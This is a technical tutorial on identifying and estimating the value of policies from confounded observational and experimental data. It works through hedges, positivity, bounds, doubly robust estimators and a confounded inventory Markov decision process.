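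Given a hedge, one can construct the two models mechanically. In both, every hidden cause is a fair coin. In the first model, every variable is the exclusive-or of all its inputs, including the hidden coins. The second model is the same, except that variables in the smaller group ignore inputs from outside it. Without intervention, each coin enters the combined exclusive-or of the roots twice and cancels out, so the models produce the same records. Setting the action removes one of the two appearances of some coin, so that coin no longer cancels. An effect is identifiable from the graph and the observational distribution exactly when no hedge exists for it or for any part of it.

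The example of the clinic with the nurse's priority score was built this way, with diet, support and fitness as the coins. Its larger group contains the score, the drug, the hormone and recovery, and its smaller group contains only recovery. Knowing the hedge helps in choosing an experiment. The hormone trial removed this one, and randomizing the score would also remove it, because that would leave the front-door graph.

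Hedges also explain why a policy that uses a context can be harder to evaluate than a fixed action. In the example of the scan and the two drugs, hidden causes link the drug X with the scan result S, and S with recovery Y. An analyst can ignore the scan when evaluating a fixed drug, but evaluating a policy π(x | s) requires the drug's joint effect on S and Y, so both become roots. The groups {X, S, Y} and {S, Y} then form a hedge.

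An experiment can break a hedge, so Lee and colleagues use a different pattern, called a thicket, for mixed data. A thicket combines hedges that share the same roots, one for each available dataset in which nobody set a root. Each hedge uses only variables that were not set in its dataset.

Suppose two drugs each affect recovery and each share a hidden cause with it. One trial randomized the first drug and another randomized the second, but no trial randomized both. In each trial, the drug that doctors still choose forms a hedge with recovery. In both of the models we construct, each drug equals its own hidden fair coin when doctors choose it, and N is 1 with probability 0.1. Recovery is N in the first model. The second model is the same except that recovery is 1 − N when both drugs differ from their coins. Each trial leaves one drug equal to its coin, so the models agree on both trials and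 on the records. If the clinic sets both drugs, both differ from their coins for a quarter of the patients. The recovery rate is then 0.1 in the first model and 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3 in the second.

The theorem of Lee and colleagues also covers evaluators who have trials but no records. In the clinic for a chronic disease, a trial would give recovery rates of 30% and 40% for the two treatments, but an evaluator could not tell from it how many patients recover when the doctors choose the treatment. If no patient responds to both treatments, 70% would recover under doctors who always chose the right one, and none would recover under doctors who always chose the wrong one. The evaluator would need the records to learn that the doctors' actual rate is 30%.

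### Positivity and the 2022 correction

The theory of mixed data needed a correction because of positivity, the condition that every combination of values can occur. Kivva and colleagues showed in 2022, using their example of one coin that sets two actions, that the rules of the do-calculus are unsound without positivity. They also showed that adding it to the definition of g-identifiability breaks the 2019 proof that the algorithm of Lee and colleagues is complete. That proof constructs two models for every thicket, and some combinations of values never occur in them. In one case, part of a variable always copies another variable, so the two never differ in the records. A definition that requires positivity excludes such models, so they cannot show that an effect is not g-identifiable.

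Kivva and colleagues replaced the algorithm and the proof. Their algorithm searches the datasets group by group, much like the original. The new proof uses two models that differ only in the probabilities of one hidden variable. The difference must change the target effect but leave all the available distributions unchanged. These are linear conditions on the probabilities, and they have a solution if the target is not a weighted sum of quantities that the data measure. A small enough difference keeps every probability above zero.

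In the same year, Lee and colleagues published an erratum. They write that the original paper left positivity implicit, and they add it to the definition. They also repair the two models, partly by adding random flips that serve the same purpose as N in the coin example. The completeness theorem therefore still holds, and it now has two proofs.

One disagreement remains over the erratum's claim that the soundness proofs do not rely on positivity. The claim is true only in the sense that each step is valid whenever its conditional probabilities exist, and in the two-action example they don't. The disagreement makes no practical difference under the amended definition.

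Kivva and colleagues' definition requires positivity in the observational distribution even if the evaluator has no observational data, while Lee and colleagues' definition requires it only in the distributions that the evaluator has. Lee and colleagues' definition is more convenient for a clinic that has a good trial of a treatment its doctors never use.

*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) shows that without any positivity requirement, no effect is identifiable if the action is an ancestor of the outcome. How much positivity is needed depends on the derivation. *On Positivity Condition for Causal Inference* (Hwang, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the requirement for each rule of the do-calculus. Rules 1 and 2 require that the values z and w can occur together under do(x), while Rule 3 requires only that w can occur under do(x).

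The front-door formula therefore works only because the drug does not fully determine the hormone level. If the drug always lowered the hormone and nothing else ever did, all patients with the same drug status would have the same hormone level, and we could not use the records to separate the hormone's effect from that of fitness.

Hwang and colleagues also note that different formulas for the same effect can have different requirements. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments strictly by a lab value. The lab value also influences a symptom, and recovery depends only on the treatment and the symptom. An analyst can't compare treatments among patients with the same lab value, because those patients all received the same treatment. The analyst can instead compare patients with the same symptom, as long as each symptom occurs with both treatments.

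For continuous variables such as doses, *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) also finds that identification can fail without positivity, but that some derivations don't need the joint density to be positive everywhere. All of this concerns combinations that can never occur. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call this a failure of deterministic positivity and distinguish it from combinations missing from a finite sample by chance, which are a problem for estimation.

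### Knowing the effect within a group

An evaluator may know an action's effect within every group of patients and still not know a policy's value. Suppose a drug x affects a hormone level w, the hormone affects recovery y, and a hidden cause affects both who takes the drug and their hormone level. Among patients with the same hormone level, the drug makes no further difference to recovery, so P(y | do(x), w) = P(y | w). But the records don't determine what share of patients would have a low hormone level if everyone took the drug. The policy's value depends on that share, so it is not identifiable.

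The conditional effect is a ratio, P(y, w | do(x)) / P(w | do(x)), and the unknown factor P(w | do(x)) cancels. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* gives a larger example. It also notes that two earlier completeness proofs for conditional effects from mixed data used models that violate positivity, and it supplies models that satisfy it. The paper leaves open the case where the datasets are conditional, for example when a trial reports recovery only for patients whose hormone level fell.

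### A range instead of a number

Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, and an analyst wants to know the reward rate if everyone received action x. The people who received x in the records would receive it again, so they contribute P(x, y), the share of records that show both x and a reward. The records don't show what x would have done for everyone else. If it would have failed for all of them, they add nothing. If it would have succeeded for all of them, they add their whole share, 1 − P(x). Since P(x, y) + 1 − P(x) = 1 − P(x, not y),

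P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ 1 − P(x, not y)

In the coin example, 5% of the records show action 1 with a reward and 45% show action 1 without a reward. The value of action 1 therefore lies between 0.05 and 0.55, a range that includes both 0.1 and 0.5. The width of such a range always equals the share of people who did not receive the action.

Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the same argument for any reward between a and b:

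P(x | s) · E[Y | s, x] + (1 − P(x | s)) · a ≤ E[Y | s, do(x)] ≤ P(x | s) · E[Y | s, x] + (1 − P(x | s)) · b

This also covers failures of positivity. If nobody in context s received x, the records do not narrow the range, which runs from a to b.

These ranges alone can't prove that one of two actions is better, because the range for the difference between their values always includes zero. The widths of the two actions' ranges add up to 1. In the chronic disease clinic, the value of treatment 1 is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the value of treatment 0 is between 0 and 0.8.

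When the data only bound a policy's value, the graph can sometimes identify the value of an alternative, which may be enough to choose between them. In the example of the scan and the two drugs, suppose the policy is to always match the drug to the scan result. Half of the records show a match with recovery and none shows a match without it, so the policy's value is between 0.5 and 1. These bounds are tight, because the two hospitals used to prove the value unidentifiable have values of 0.5 and 1. The graph identifies the value of always giving the same drug, which is 0.5 for either drug. Matching is therefore at least as good as either fixed drug in every model that fits the data and the graph, so the hospital can safely prefer it without knowing its exact value.

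### Narrowing the range with an experiment

A surrogate experiment may narrow the range of possible values without reducing it to a single value. In the coin example, suppose the clinic sends letters recommending action 1 to a random group of people, and the letters can affect the reward only through the action. If 80% of recipients take the action and 10% of those get the reward, then 8% of all recipients take the action and get the reward, and 72% take it and don't. Because the letters are sent at random and don't affect the reward once someone sets the action, the same inequality holds among recipients. The value of action 1 is therefore between 0.08 and 0.28, which rules out the model where its value is 0.5.

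The range is still 0.2 wide because nobody knows how the 20% who ignored the letter would have fared had they followed it. A more persuasive letter would narrow the range further, and a letter that everyone followed would amount to an experiment on the action itself.

Some experiments don't narrow the range. In the hospital where the treatment team examines the patients and ignores the stickers, randomizing the stickers only reproduces the existing records, so the range for the drug stays at 0.32 to 0.82. As Gao and colleagues note, an additional dataset can only exclude models, so with unlimited data it either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged.

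Even direct experiments leave some questions open. Maringgele and Etesami consider the share of people who would get a reward with one action but not with the other. This share is the most that any policy could gain over giving everyone the second action. In their example, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 based on the records. A trial of either action guarantees a range no wider than 0.5, and trials of both guarantee one no wider than 0.4. The range may not narrow to a single value because no trial shows what would have happened to the same person under both actions.

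For larger problems, *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) gives a general method that works with any causal graph whose recorded variables have finitely many values, and with any mix of observational and experimental data. The ends of the range are the minimum and maximum of a polynomial, and the paper's algorithm approximates them from finite samples.

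### Choosing a policy when ranges overlap

A cautious evaluator can choose the policy whose value has the highest lower limit. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this idea to a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns how valuable each action is in each situation. For actions the demonstrator did not take, this version assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. The resulting policy's true value is at least as high as the calculated limit.

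The video game Pong illustrates the problem. The demonstrator sees the whole screen, but the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so center shots look better than they are. Standard networks that learned from these games did not find an effective policy. In tests on twelve Atari games, the cautious version beat the standard one in every game where something that only the demonstrator saw affected the outcome.

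The guarantee applies to the policy's value and does not mean the policy is the best one. For a single decision with a reward of 0 or 1, the lower limit for action x is P(x, y). The rule therefore selects the action with the most recorded successes, which favors actions the doctors took often. In the chronic disease clinic, it selects treatment 1, whose lower limit is 0.3, over treatment 0, whose lower limit is 0, although treatment 0 is better.

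*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* describes a conservative practice of acting only when the lower limit on a policy's recovery rate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is the doctors' current recovery rate, which is a natural choice, no new policy can pass without further assumptions or experiments. The lower limit counts only recorded recoveries in which the doctors' action agreed with the policy, so it can never exceed the rate of all recorded recoveries.

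One remedy is to assume a limit on the strength of hidden confounding. In the marginal sensitivity model, hidden facts about a person can raise or lower the odds of receiving an action by at most a factor Λ, compared with the odds for everyone in the same context. Λ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For action 1 in the coin example, the ranges are:

| Limit on confounding | Lowest value | Highest value |
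|---|---|---|
| Λ = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Λ = 2 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Λ = 9 | 0.056 | 0.5 |
| No limit | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A value of 0.5 is possible only if Λ is at least 9. An evaluator who thinks that hidden facts could at most double the odds can rule out that value. The evaluator can't check that judgment against the records, so it has to come from people who know how the decisions were made. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an application to sepsis with Λ between 1.4 and 2.5. Compared with the usual emphasis on intravenous fluids, the robust policy relied more on drugs that raise blood pressure, which agrees with earlier clinical meta-analyses.

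*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses this model to calculate two criteria, one for a new policy's value and one for its improvement over the old policy. The improvement can be easier to establish because patients whom both policies would treat the same way don't affect the comparison. If the range is still wide, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises against trusting the evaluation until new data resolve the confounding.

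An evaluator with a valid instrument, such as the random letters, doesn't need to guess Λ. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) tests this in simulations. Without hidden confounding, standard methods chose the best treatment for about 78% to 93% of the simulated patients, but they got worse quickly as confounding grew. Methods based on the instrument's ranges stayed close to the best worst-case rule. That rule also gradually did worse, because stronger confounding widened the ranges.

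A range of possible values for a policy covers only the kinds of uncertainty used to calculate it. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) examines a benchmark for treating sepsis in intensive care, where some policies choose treatments that the records don't support. It calculates a range for each policy's value from the worst and best assumptions about those treatments. But the benchmark's summary of a patient's condition can also hide a confounder, and the paper finds that this causes errors the ranges don't cover.

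Evaluators can also use the ranges to choose an experiment. In the clinic for a chronic disease, either treatment could turn out to be 0.5 worse than the other, and the clinic would learn more from a trial of treatment 0, which its doctors seldom used. That trial would find a value of 0.4. Treatment 1 would still have a range of 0.3 to 0.5, so the clinic could lose at most 0.1 by choosing either one. A trial of treatment 1 would find a value of 0.3 and leave treatment 0 anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so even the safer choice, treatment 0, could turn out to be 0.3 worse than treatment 1.

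## How is an identified value estimated from limited data?

The formulas so far use exact probability distributions, but an evaluator has only a finite number of records. The simplest solution is the plug-in estimate, which replaces each probability in the formula with the matching frequency in the data. In *Causality and Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Bannon, Song and colleagues (2020) describe this approach as estimating the joint distribution of the recorded variables, rewriting the effect with the do-calculus, and computing the result from the estimated distribution.

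Suppose the front-door clinic has records of 200 patients. Of the 100 who did not take the drug, 20 have low hormone levels, and 12 of those 20 recover. If the other frequencies also match the true rates, the plug-in value of giving everyone the drug is 0.65, as before. If only 10 of the 20 had recovered, the estimate would be 0.61. The estimate depends heavily on these 20 people, even though they never took the drug, because the formula uses their recovery rate to separate the hormone's effect from that of fitness.

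When many variables are recorded, most combinations of their values contain few patients or none. The evaluator then has to fit models that use data from similar patients, and any error in those models carries over into the estimate.

### Doubly robust estimates

For a single decision without hidden confounding, there are two models to choose from. A reward model m(s, x) predicts the reward of action x in context s, and averaging its predictions over the target policy's choices gives a regression estimate. A model of the behavior policy b(x | s) supplies the weights for inverse probability weighting. The doubly robust estimate uses both. For each record (s, x, y) it computes

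Σ_{x′} π(x′ | s) · m(s, x′) + [π(x | s) / b(x | s)] · (y − m(s, x))

and then averages over the records. The first term is the regression estimate, and the second uses the weighted prediction errors to correct it.

Take the clinic that assigned treatment 0 to 20 of every hundred patients by a biased coin, 8 of whom recovered. The true value of "always treatment 0" is 0.4. The table shows what happens if one or both models are wrong:

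| Predicted recovery rate | Assumed chance of treatment 0 | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (right) | 0.25 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.20 (right) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.25 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.05 (wrong) | 0.60 | 1.60 | −0.20 |

The estimate is correct if either model is correct. If both are wrong, their errors multiply, as Bannon and colleagues show with a general formula. In the third row, the reward model is off by 0.2 and the assumed probability is too high by a fifth of the assumed value, so the estimate is off by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But two bad models can also do worse than regression alone, as in the last row, where they produce a negative recovery rate.

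If the clinic's software stored the probabilities it used, b is known and the estimate is unbiased whatever the reward model predicts. A better reward model then only reduces the noise.

Multiplying the errors matters most with flexible machine learning models, whose errors often shrink slowly as records are added. Suppose each model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, each error is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Their product is about 0.01, the same order as the sampling error of a simple average, which shrinks like n^(−1/2). Double machine learning uses this fact. It also fits the models on one part of the data and computes the estimate on another, so that a model that has fit noise in its training records doesn't appear more accurate than it is. The parts then swap roles, and the evaluator averages the results.

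### Rare actions and long horizons

Even with the right probabilities, weighting can be very noisy. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records and the true recovery rate on treatment 0 is 0.4. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, depends on how often the clinic used that treatment:

| Chance of treatment 0 | Weight | Standard error, weighting | Standard error, doubly robust with a correct reward model |
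|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.043 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.200 | 0.155 |

In the last row, only about ten patients received treatment 0, and one more recovery among them raises the weighting estimate by 0.1. The doubly robust estimate helps a little, but it can't make up for having so few patients. Positivity holds because the two policies share actions, but overlap fails in practice because too few records contain those actions.

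Capping the weights reduces the noise but adds bias. With a cap of 10, the weighting estimate in the last row would average 0.04 instead of 0.4. Another option, the self-normalized estimate, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) lists it among several estimators that become unbiased as the data grow, and notes that practitioners have little guidance on which to use.

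When a policy makes several decisions, a record's weight is the product of its weights at each step. Suppose the behavior policy tosses a fair coin at every step and the target policy always takes action 1. After ten steps, one record in 1,024 matches the target policy, and its weight is 1,024. After twenty steps, about one in a million does. A log of 10,000 records then has a 99% chance of containing no match, in which case the weighting estimate is 0. The usual formula for the standard error also gives 0, which wrongly suggests that the estimate is precise.

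Policies that differ only slightly have the same problem after more steps. If the target policy takes action 1 with probability 0.6 and the policy that collected the data took it with probability 0.5, the weights at each step are 1.2 and 0.8, and the average squared weight is 1.04. Over T steps the weights are multiplied together, and the average square of their product is 1.04^T. Dividing the number of records by 1.04^T gives a rough effective sample size. For 10,000 records, it is about 6,800 after ten steps, 200 after a hundred and 4 after two hundred.

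### Double machine learning for other formulas

Many identified values cannot be estimated just by averaging over recorded contexts. Guo and Nabi (2024) observe in *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables* that the theory of identification with hidden variables is well established, but methods for estimating the more complicated formulas remain underdeveloped.

*Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects Through Double Machine Learning* (Jung, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) gives an algorithm that covers every effect identifiable from observational data. The algorithm returns the formula for the effect and an influence function, which measures how much the formula's result would change if records of a given kind became slightly more common. The function's average over the data estimates the main error that imperfect models cause in the plug-in estimate, so adding that average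 removes most of the error. The doubly robust estimate above is the simplest case of this method.

When a formula draws on several experiments, the correction has to combine them too. In the example of the two drugs, one trial gives the blood pressure drug's effect on blood pressure, and the other gives the risk of heart disease at each blood pressure level on the diabetes drug. Suppose 400 patients in the second trial received the diabetes drug, and half of them had high blood pressure. Of the 200 with normal blood pressure, 10 developed heart disease, as did 70 of the other 200. The raw rate is 0.20. But on the blood pressure drug, only 20% of patients have high blood pressure. The evaluator therefore gives the patients with normal blood pressure a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the rest a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4:

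(10 × 1.6 + 70 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.11

This matches the earlier value for both drugs together. A regression estimate would instead fit the risk at each blood pressure level in the second trial and average the predictions over the patients in the first trial.

Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2023), in *Estimating Joint Treatment Effects by Combining Multiple Experiments*, analyze both methods and a doubly robust combination of them. Errors in the reward model pass fully into the regression estimate, and errors in the weights pass fully into the weighting estimate. The combined estimate's error consists of the sampling errors from both trials plus the product of the errors in the reward model and the weights. Their result requires patients' baseline characteristics to have the same distribution in both trials.

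Jung, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Causal Effects Identifiable from a Combination of Observations and Experiments*, extend this to every g-identifiable effect. They rewrite the identification algorithm so that its output consists of pieces that resemble ordinary adjustment formulas, each of which may use several datasets. The estimator computes a doubly robust estimate of each piece and then adds, multiplies or divides the pieces as the formula requires. Its error is of order

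Σ 1/√n_i + Σ (regression error × weight error)

where n_i is the number of relevant records in dataset i. If every fitted model's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest dataset, the total error shrinks like n^(−1/2).

The estimator is also multiply robust. Within a piece, each regression is fitted to the predictions of the one after it, so an error in a later regression carries into the earlier ones. The estimate still converges to the true value if, at every step, either the weights are correct or that regression and all later ones are correct. The main theorem assumes that all variables are discrete and that every combination of values has a probability above a fixed minimum, although an appendix allows some variables to be continuous.

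These results are for fixed actions, but they extend to policies through the earlier decomposition because the policy's probabilities are known and add no error.

### How the estimator performed

Jung and colleagues test the estimator on two simulated problems. One is a version of the two drugs. In the other, past income affects eligibility for a training program, eligibility affects enrollment, and enrollment affects salary. Observational records show how eligibility affects enrollment, and an experiment on enrollment shows its effect on salary. All variables are yes-or-no, and past income is represented by ten of them. The models are boosted decision trees with default settings, and the weights are capped at 10. For each sample size from 200 to 1,000 per dataset, the researchers ran 100 simulations and measured the average absolute error under four conditions:

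- With the models fitted normally, the regression, weighting and combined estimates all converged to the true effect.
- With artificial noise that shrank like n^(−1/4) added to the models, the combined estimate converged fastest.
- With regressions trained on random inputs, the combined estimate still converged, while the estimate that used only those regressions did not.
- With weights trained on wrong inputs, the combined estimate again converged, and the estimate that used only those weights did not.

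The paper shows the errors in box plots and gives no table of values. The simulations support the theory, but they were deliberately set up with the conditions that favor the combined estimator. Their datasets are also the same size, so they do not test the common case of a small trial and a large log.

A further test uses Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned children to classes of different sizes from kindergarten to third grade. Jung and colleagues made two partial datasets from it. One contains only kindergarten class sizes and later results. For the other, they selectively dropped records so that background characteristics such as free school lunches became linked to kindergarten class size, then hid those characteristics. The goal was to estimate the joint effect of kindergarten and third-grade class sizes on third-grade results, which the full experiment measures directly.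 They report that the combined estimator was consistently reliable.

This is a better test than a simulation because the outcomes are real, so the graph's assumptions might not hold. For instance, the graph assumes that kindergarten class size affects third-grade results only through second-grade results. But the hidden confounding was artificial, and its structure matched the graph.

### Datasets of unequal size

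The guarantee depends on the smallest dataset, but a dataset's size alone doesn't determine how much it limits the estimate. In the two-drug example, suppose 400 patients received the relevant drug in each trial. The plug-in estimate of 0.11 then has a standard error of about 0.015. Expanding the blood pressure group to 4,000 patients lowers the standard error only to 0.014, while expanding the diabetes group to 4,000 lowers it to 0.007. The diabetes group matters more because its data are used to estimate two risks, one of them from patients whose blood pressure is unlike that of the people who would take both drugs.

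Adding data can even make an estimate worse. Suppose two hospitals with similar patients each contribute 1,000 records. One randomly gives treatment 0 to half of its patients, and the other to 1%. Averaging their two weighting estimates gives a standard error of 0.10, four times that of using the first hospital alone. Pooling the records and dividing by the overall 25.5% chance of treatment 0 avoids this, giving a standard error of 0.025, slightly lower than the first hospital's. The less noisy weighting scheme varies from case to case, but Kallus, Saito and Uehara derive an estimator for data from several behavior policies that has the lowest possible variance in every case.

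Old records pose a different problem because they may be biased. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Combining experimental and historical data for policy evaluation*, consider an experiment with two arms and a historical dataset that covers only the control arm. They weight the two sources to minimize the mean squared error. For example, suppose the experiment's estimate for the control arm has a standard error of 0.04 and the historical estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The historical estimate should get 94% of the weight if it is unbiased, but only 14% if it has a bias of 0.1. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the bias from the same noisy experiment, so the paper also develops a more cautious version of the method.

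### A pretrained network in place of a formula

CIDER-FM, Gao and colleagues' graph-free network, needs no formula either. For each training task, a program draws a random graph with 4 to 10 recorded variables, often with hidden confounders, and gives it random mechanisms. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the outcomes the simulated system produces under a new intervention. After training, the network processes the tables for a new problem in a single pass, with no further fitting.

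Gao and colleagues first tested CIDER-FM on 560 new simulated systems with linear effects. Its mean squared error in predicting the true average outcome was 95, compared with 472 for a version trained only on observational data and given the same number of rows. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the experiments, because the observation-only version explained none of the variation in the true averages in the median system. TabPFN, a general network for tables that does not distinguish interventions from observations, explained 90% of it from the same observational rows, and CIDER-FM explained 95%. In 512 systems with more complicated mechanisms, CIDER-FM and its observation-only version had nearly equal errors in predicting individual outcomes, 289 and 299, with standard errors of about 95.

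Another test sorts problems by whether the target is identifiable under the true graph. The figures are the average share of variation explained, with CIDER-FM first and the observation-only version second:

| Target | Linear effects | Nonlinear effects |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable from observation alone | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.43 |
| Identifiable only with the experiments | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
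| Not identifiable | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.48 |

When effects are linear, the experiments help most where theory predicts they should, but they help least there when effects are nonlinear, so identification can't explain all of the differences.

A correct identification formula helps only if the models used in it are adequate. In the same test, when the experiments were needed and effects were linear, an estimator that used the true graph, the identification formula and ordinary linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.67 for CIDER-FM. When effects were nonlinear, its error was 12.0, compared with 2.7 for CIDER-FM.

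If the target isn't identifiable, CIDER-FM still returns a single distribution, which is at best the weighted average described earlier. The output doesn't indicate that the target is unidentifiable, and the evaluator can't use it to determine the range of values the data allow.

Gao and colleagues also examine two linear systems that an experiment can distinguish. Z → T → Y and Y → T → Z generate identical observational data but respond differently when someone sets T. With 256 observational rows, the network's 90% interval for the outcome was 3.33 wide, and 64 more observational rows left it unchanged. Adding 64 rows from an experiment on Z instead narrowed it to 2.59. The interval contained about 93% of the true distribution in each case. It covers individual outcomes, which vary, so it would be 1.43 wide even with perfect knowledge of the system. A policy's value is an average, so this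 is not a confidence interval for that value.

The one physical test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with colored lamps, polarizers and sensors. The task was to predict how changing the red lamp affects a light sensor, with the polarizer settings hidden. CIDER-FM received 96 observational rows and 96 rows from an experiment on the green lamp. Its mean squared error was 6,810, which is 25% lower than TabPFN's. But the version given only observational data scored 6,861 and Bayesian linear regression scored 7,099, with standard errors of 340 to 400, so the test does not show that the experimental data helped. All the tests used at most ten variables, and their experiments set one variable at a time.

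### Reporting uncertainty when ranking policies

To rank two policies, an evaluator should report an interval for the difference between their values. Separate intervals can overlap even when the data show a difference, because both estimates use the same records and share much of their error. Suppose 1,000 patients received one of two treatments by a fair coin, and two policies disagree about a tenth of the patients. In that tenth, 60% recover under the first policy and 30% under the second. If the policies' estimated values are 0.40 and 0.37, their 95% intervals are about 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.32 to 0.42, which overlap heavily. But the patients whom both policies treat alike cancel out of the difference. Its standard error is 0.013 and its 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.056, so the data favor the first policy.

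When an evaluator compares many policies, the one with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose value was overestimated by chance. If twenty policies are all worth 0.40 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.025, the highest estimate will average about 0.447. The evaluator can correct for this by choosing the winner on one half of the records and estimating its value on the other half. Alternatively, the evaluator can widen the intervals so that together they cover the values of all twenty policies. For 95% confidence, a simple correction extends each interval to about 3 standard errors on either side instead of 2.

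These intervals rely on a normal approximation, which fails when a few records have most of the total weight. The evaluator should also report the effective sample size and the largest weight for each policy.

Sampling error also affects the bounds on a value that isn't identifiable. In the coin example, the value of action 1 lies between 0.05 and 0.55. With 1,000 records, an evaluator has to widen that range to about 0.04 to 0.58 to allow for sampling error. More records would reduce the widening, but they wouldn't narrow the range beyond 0.05 to 0.55.

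## What changes when decisions run over many steps?

In a sequence of decisions, each action affects both its reward and the situation the agent faces next. An evaluator needs to know how good each action is in each situation and how likely each situation is to come next. A hidden confounder can distort the estimates of both.

### A graph that repeats

The standard model for long sequences is the Markov decision process. At each step i there is a state Sᵢ, an action Xᵢ and a reward Yᵢ. Its causal graph repeats one pattern: the state influences the action, and state and action together influence the reward and the next state. No arrow skips a step, so the current state holds everything from the past that matters. The mechanisms also stay the same, so two tables describe the process however long it runs:

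R(s, x) = E[Yᵢ | s, do(x)]

T(s, x, s′) = P(Sᵢ₊₁ = s′ | s, do(x))

From these, the evaluator can compute the value of following policy π from state s by solving the Bellman equation,

V(s) = Σ_x π(x | s) · [R(s, x) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s, x, s′) · V(s′)]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy that earns an average reward of r per day in every state has a value of r/(1 − γ).

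In the textbook model, nothing hidden influences the action. A confounded Markov decision process adds two-headed arrows between each action and its reward, the next state, or both. With these arrows, replacing do(x) with x in the two tables is a mistake, as it was in the clinic.

### The inventory manager

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with a store whose stock is either full (S = 1) or empty (S = 0) each morning. The manager either restocks (X = 1) or doesn't, and the store either makes a profit that day (Y = 1) or doesn't. Each day has three independent hidden inputs. U₁ is 1 with probability 0.9, and U₂ and U₃ are each 1 with probability 0.1. The equations are:

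X = S ⊕ U₁

Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃

next S = (S or X) ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂

U₁ is a hidden confounder because it appears in all three. In the manager's records, S ⊕ X always equals U₁, so the second equation reduces to Y = U₃. The average reward is therefore 0.1 for every state and action. If a policy sets X instead, U₁ no longer cancels:

| Stock | Restock? | Profit, records | Profit, if set | Full next day, records | Full next day, if set |
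|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Empty | Yes | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Full | No | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Full | Yes | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The best policy is to restock exactly when the store is full. It earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 a day.

This policy is counterintuitive and the opposite of what the paper's own description implies, which is a profit for refilling an empty store or leaving a full one alone. The rule is reversed because U₁, which the paper describes as an operation error, occurs nine days in ten. If errors occurred one day in ten, the same equations would give 0.82 for the sensible policy of restocking when empty, but the records would still show 0.1 everywhere.

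The manager does so badly because the choice is wrong every day. The store needs X to equal S when U₁ = 1 and to differ from S when U₁ = 0, and the manager does the opposite in both cases. The store profits only when U₃ reverses the result. A policy that doesn't observe U₁ is right nine days in ten.

With γ = 0.9, the manager's value is 0.1/0.1 = 1 and the best policy's is 8.2. An analyst who put the recorded tables into the Bellman equation would get 1 for every policy and have no reason to prefer any of them. (The paper prints 9 for these values, which doesn't follow from its formula. It then breaks the tie in favor of restocking exactly when empty, which is really worth 1.8.)

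The transition table can cause errors even if the rewards are right. In the records, the days with an empty store and no restocking are exactly the days when U₁ = 0, so the store is full the next morning only 10% of the time. A policy of never restocking also applies on the other days, which raises that figure to 82%. An analyst who had the correct rewards but took the transitions from the records would conclude that never restocking leaves the store empty on 90% of mornings and earns 0.756 a day in the long run. In fact, the policy would leave the store empty on half of mornings and earn 0.5 a day.

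Testing the records for the Markov property would not reveal the problem, because they have it. So do data from an experiment, with different tables. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the recorded tables never determine the experimental ones in this kind of graph. For the store, an alternative model is

Y = U₃, next S = (S and X) ⊕ U₂

with the manager's rule unchanged. It generates exactly the same records, yet every policy earns 0.1 a day. (The paper's own alternative carries the stock over without the "and X". That doesn't match the records, since a full store without restocking would then be full again 90% of the time instead of 10%.)

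If the store restocked at random for a while, the problem would disappear. Both tables are the same under any policy that sets the action based only on the state, so the analyst can pool data from several such policies.

### The sequential backdoor condition

A hidden cause of an action does no harm if it reaches the reward only through variables that the analyst can hold fixed. The sequential backdoor condition makes this precise for a series of actions. Pearl and Robins stated it in 1995 for plans that fix every action in advance, and Bareinboim and colleagues extend it to policies that respond to what they observe. The analyst checks each action in turn:

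1. Redraw the graph so that all later actions follow the policy under evaluation.
2. Remove the arrows out of the current action.
3. Check whether the earlier actions and the contexts observed so far d-separate the current action from the reward.

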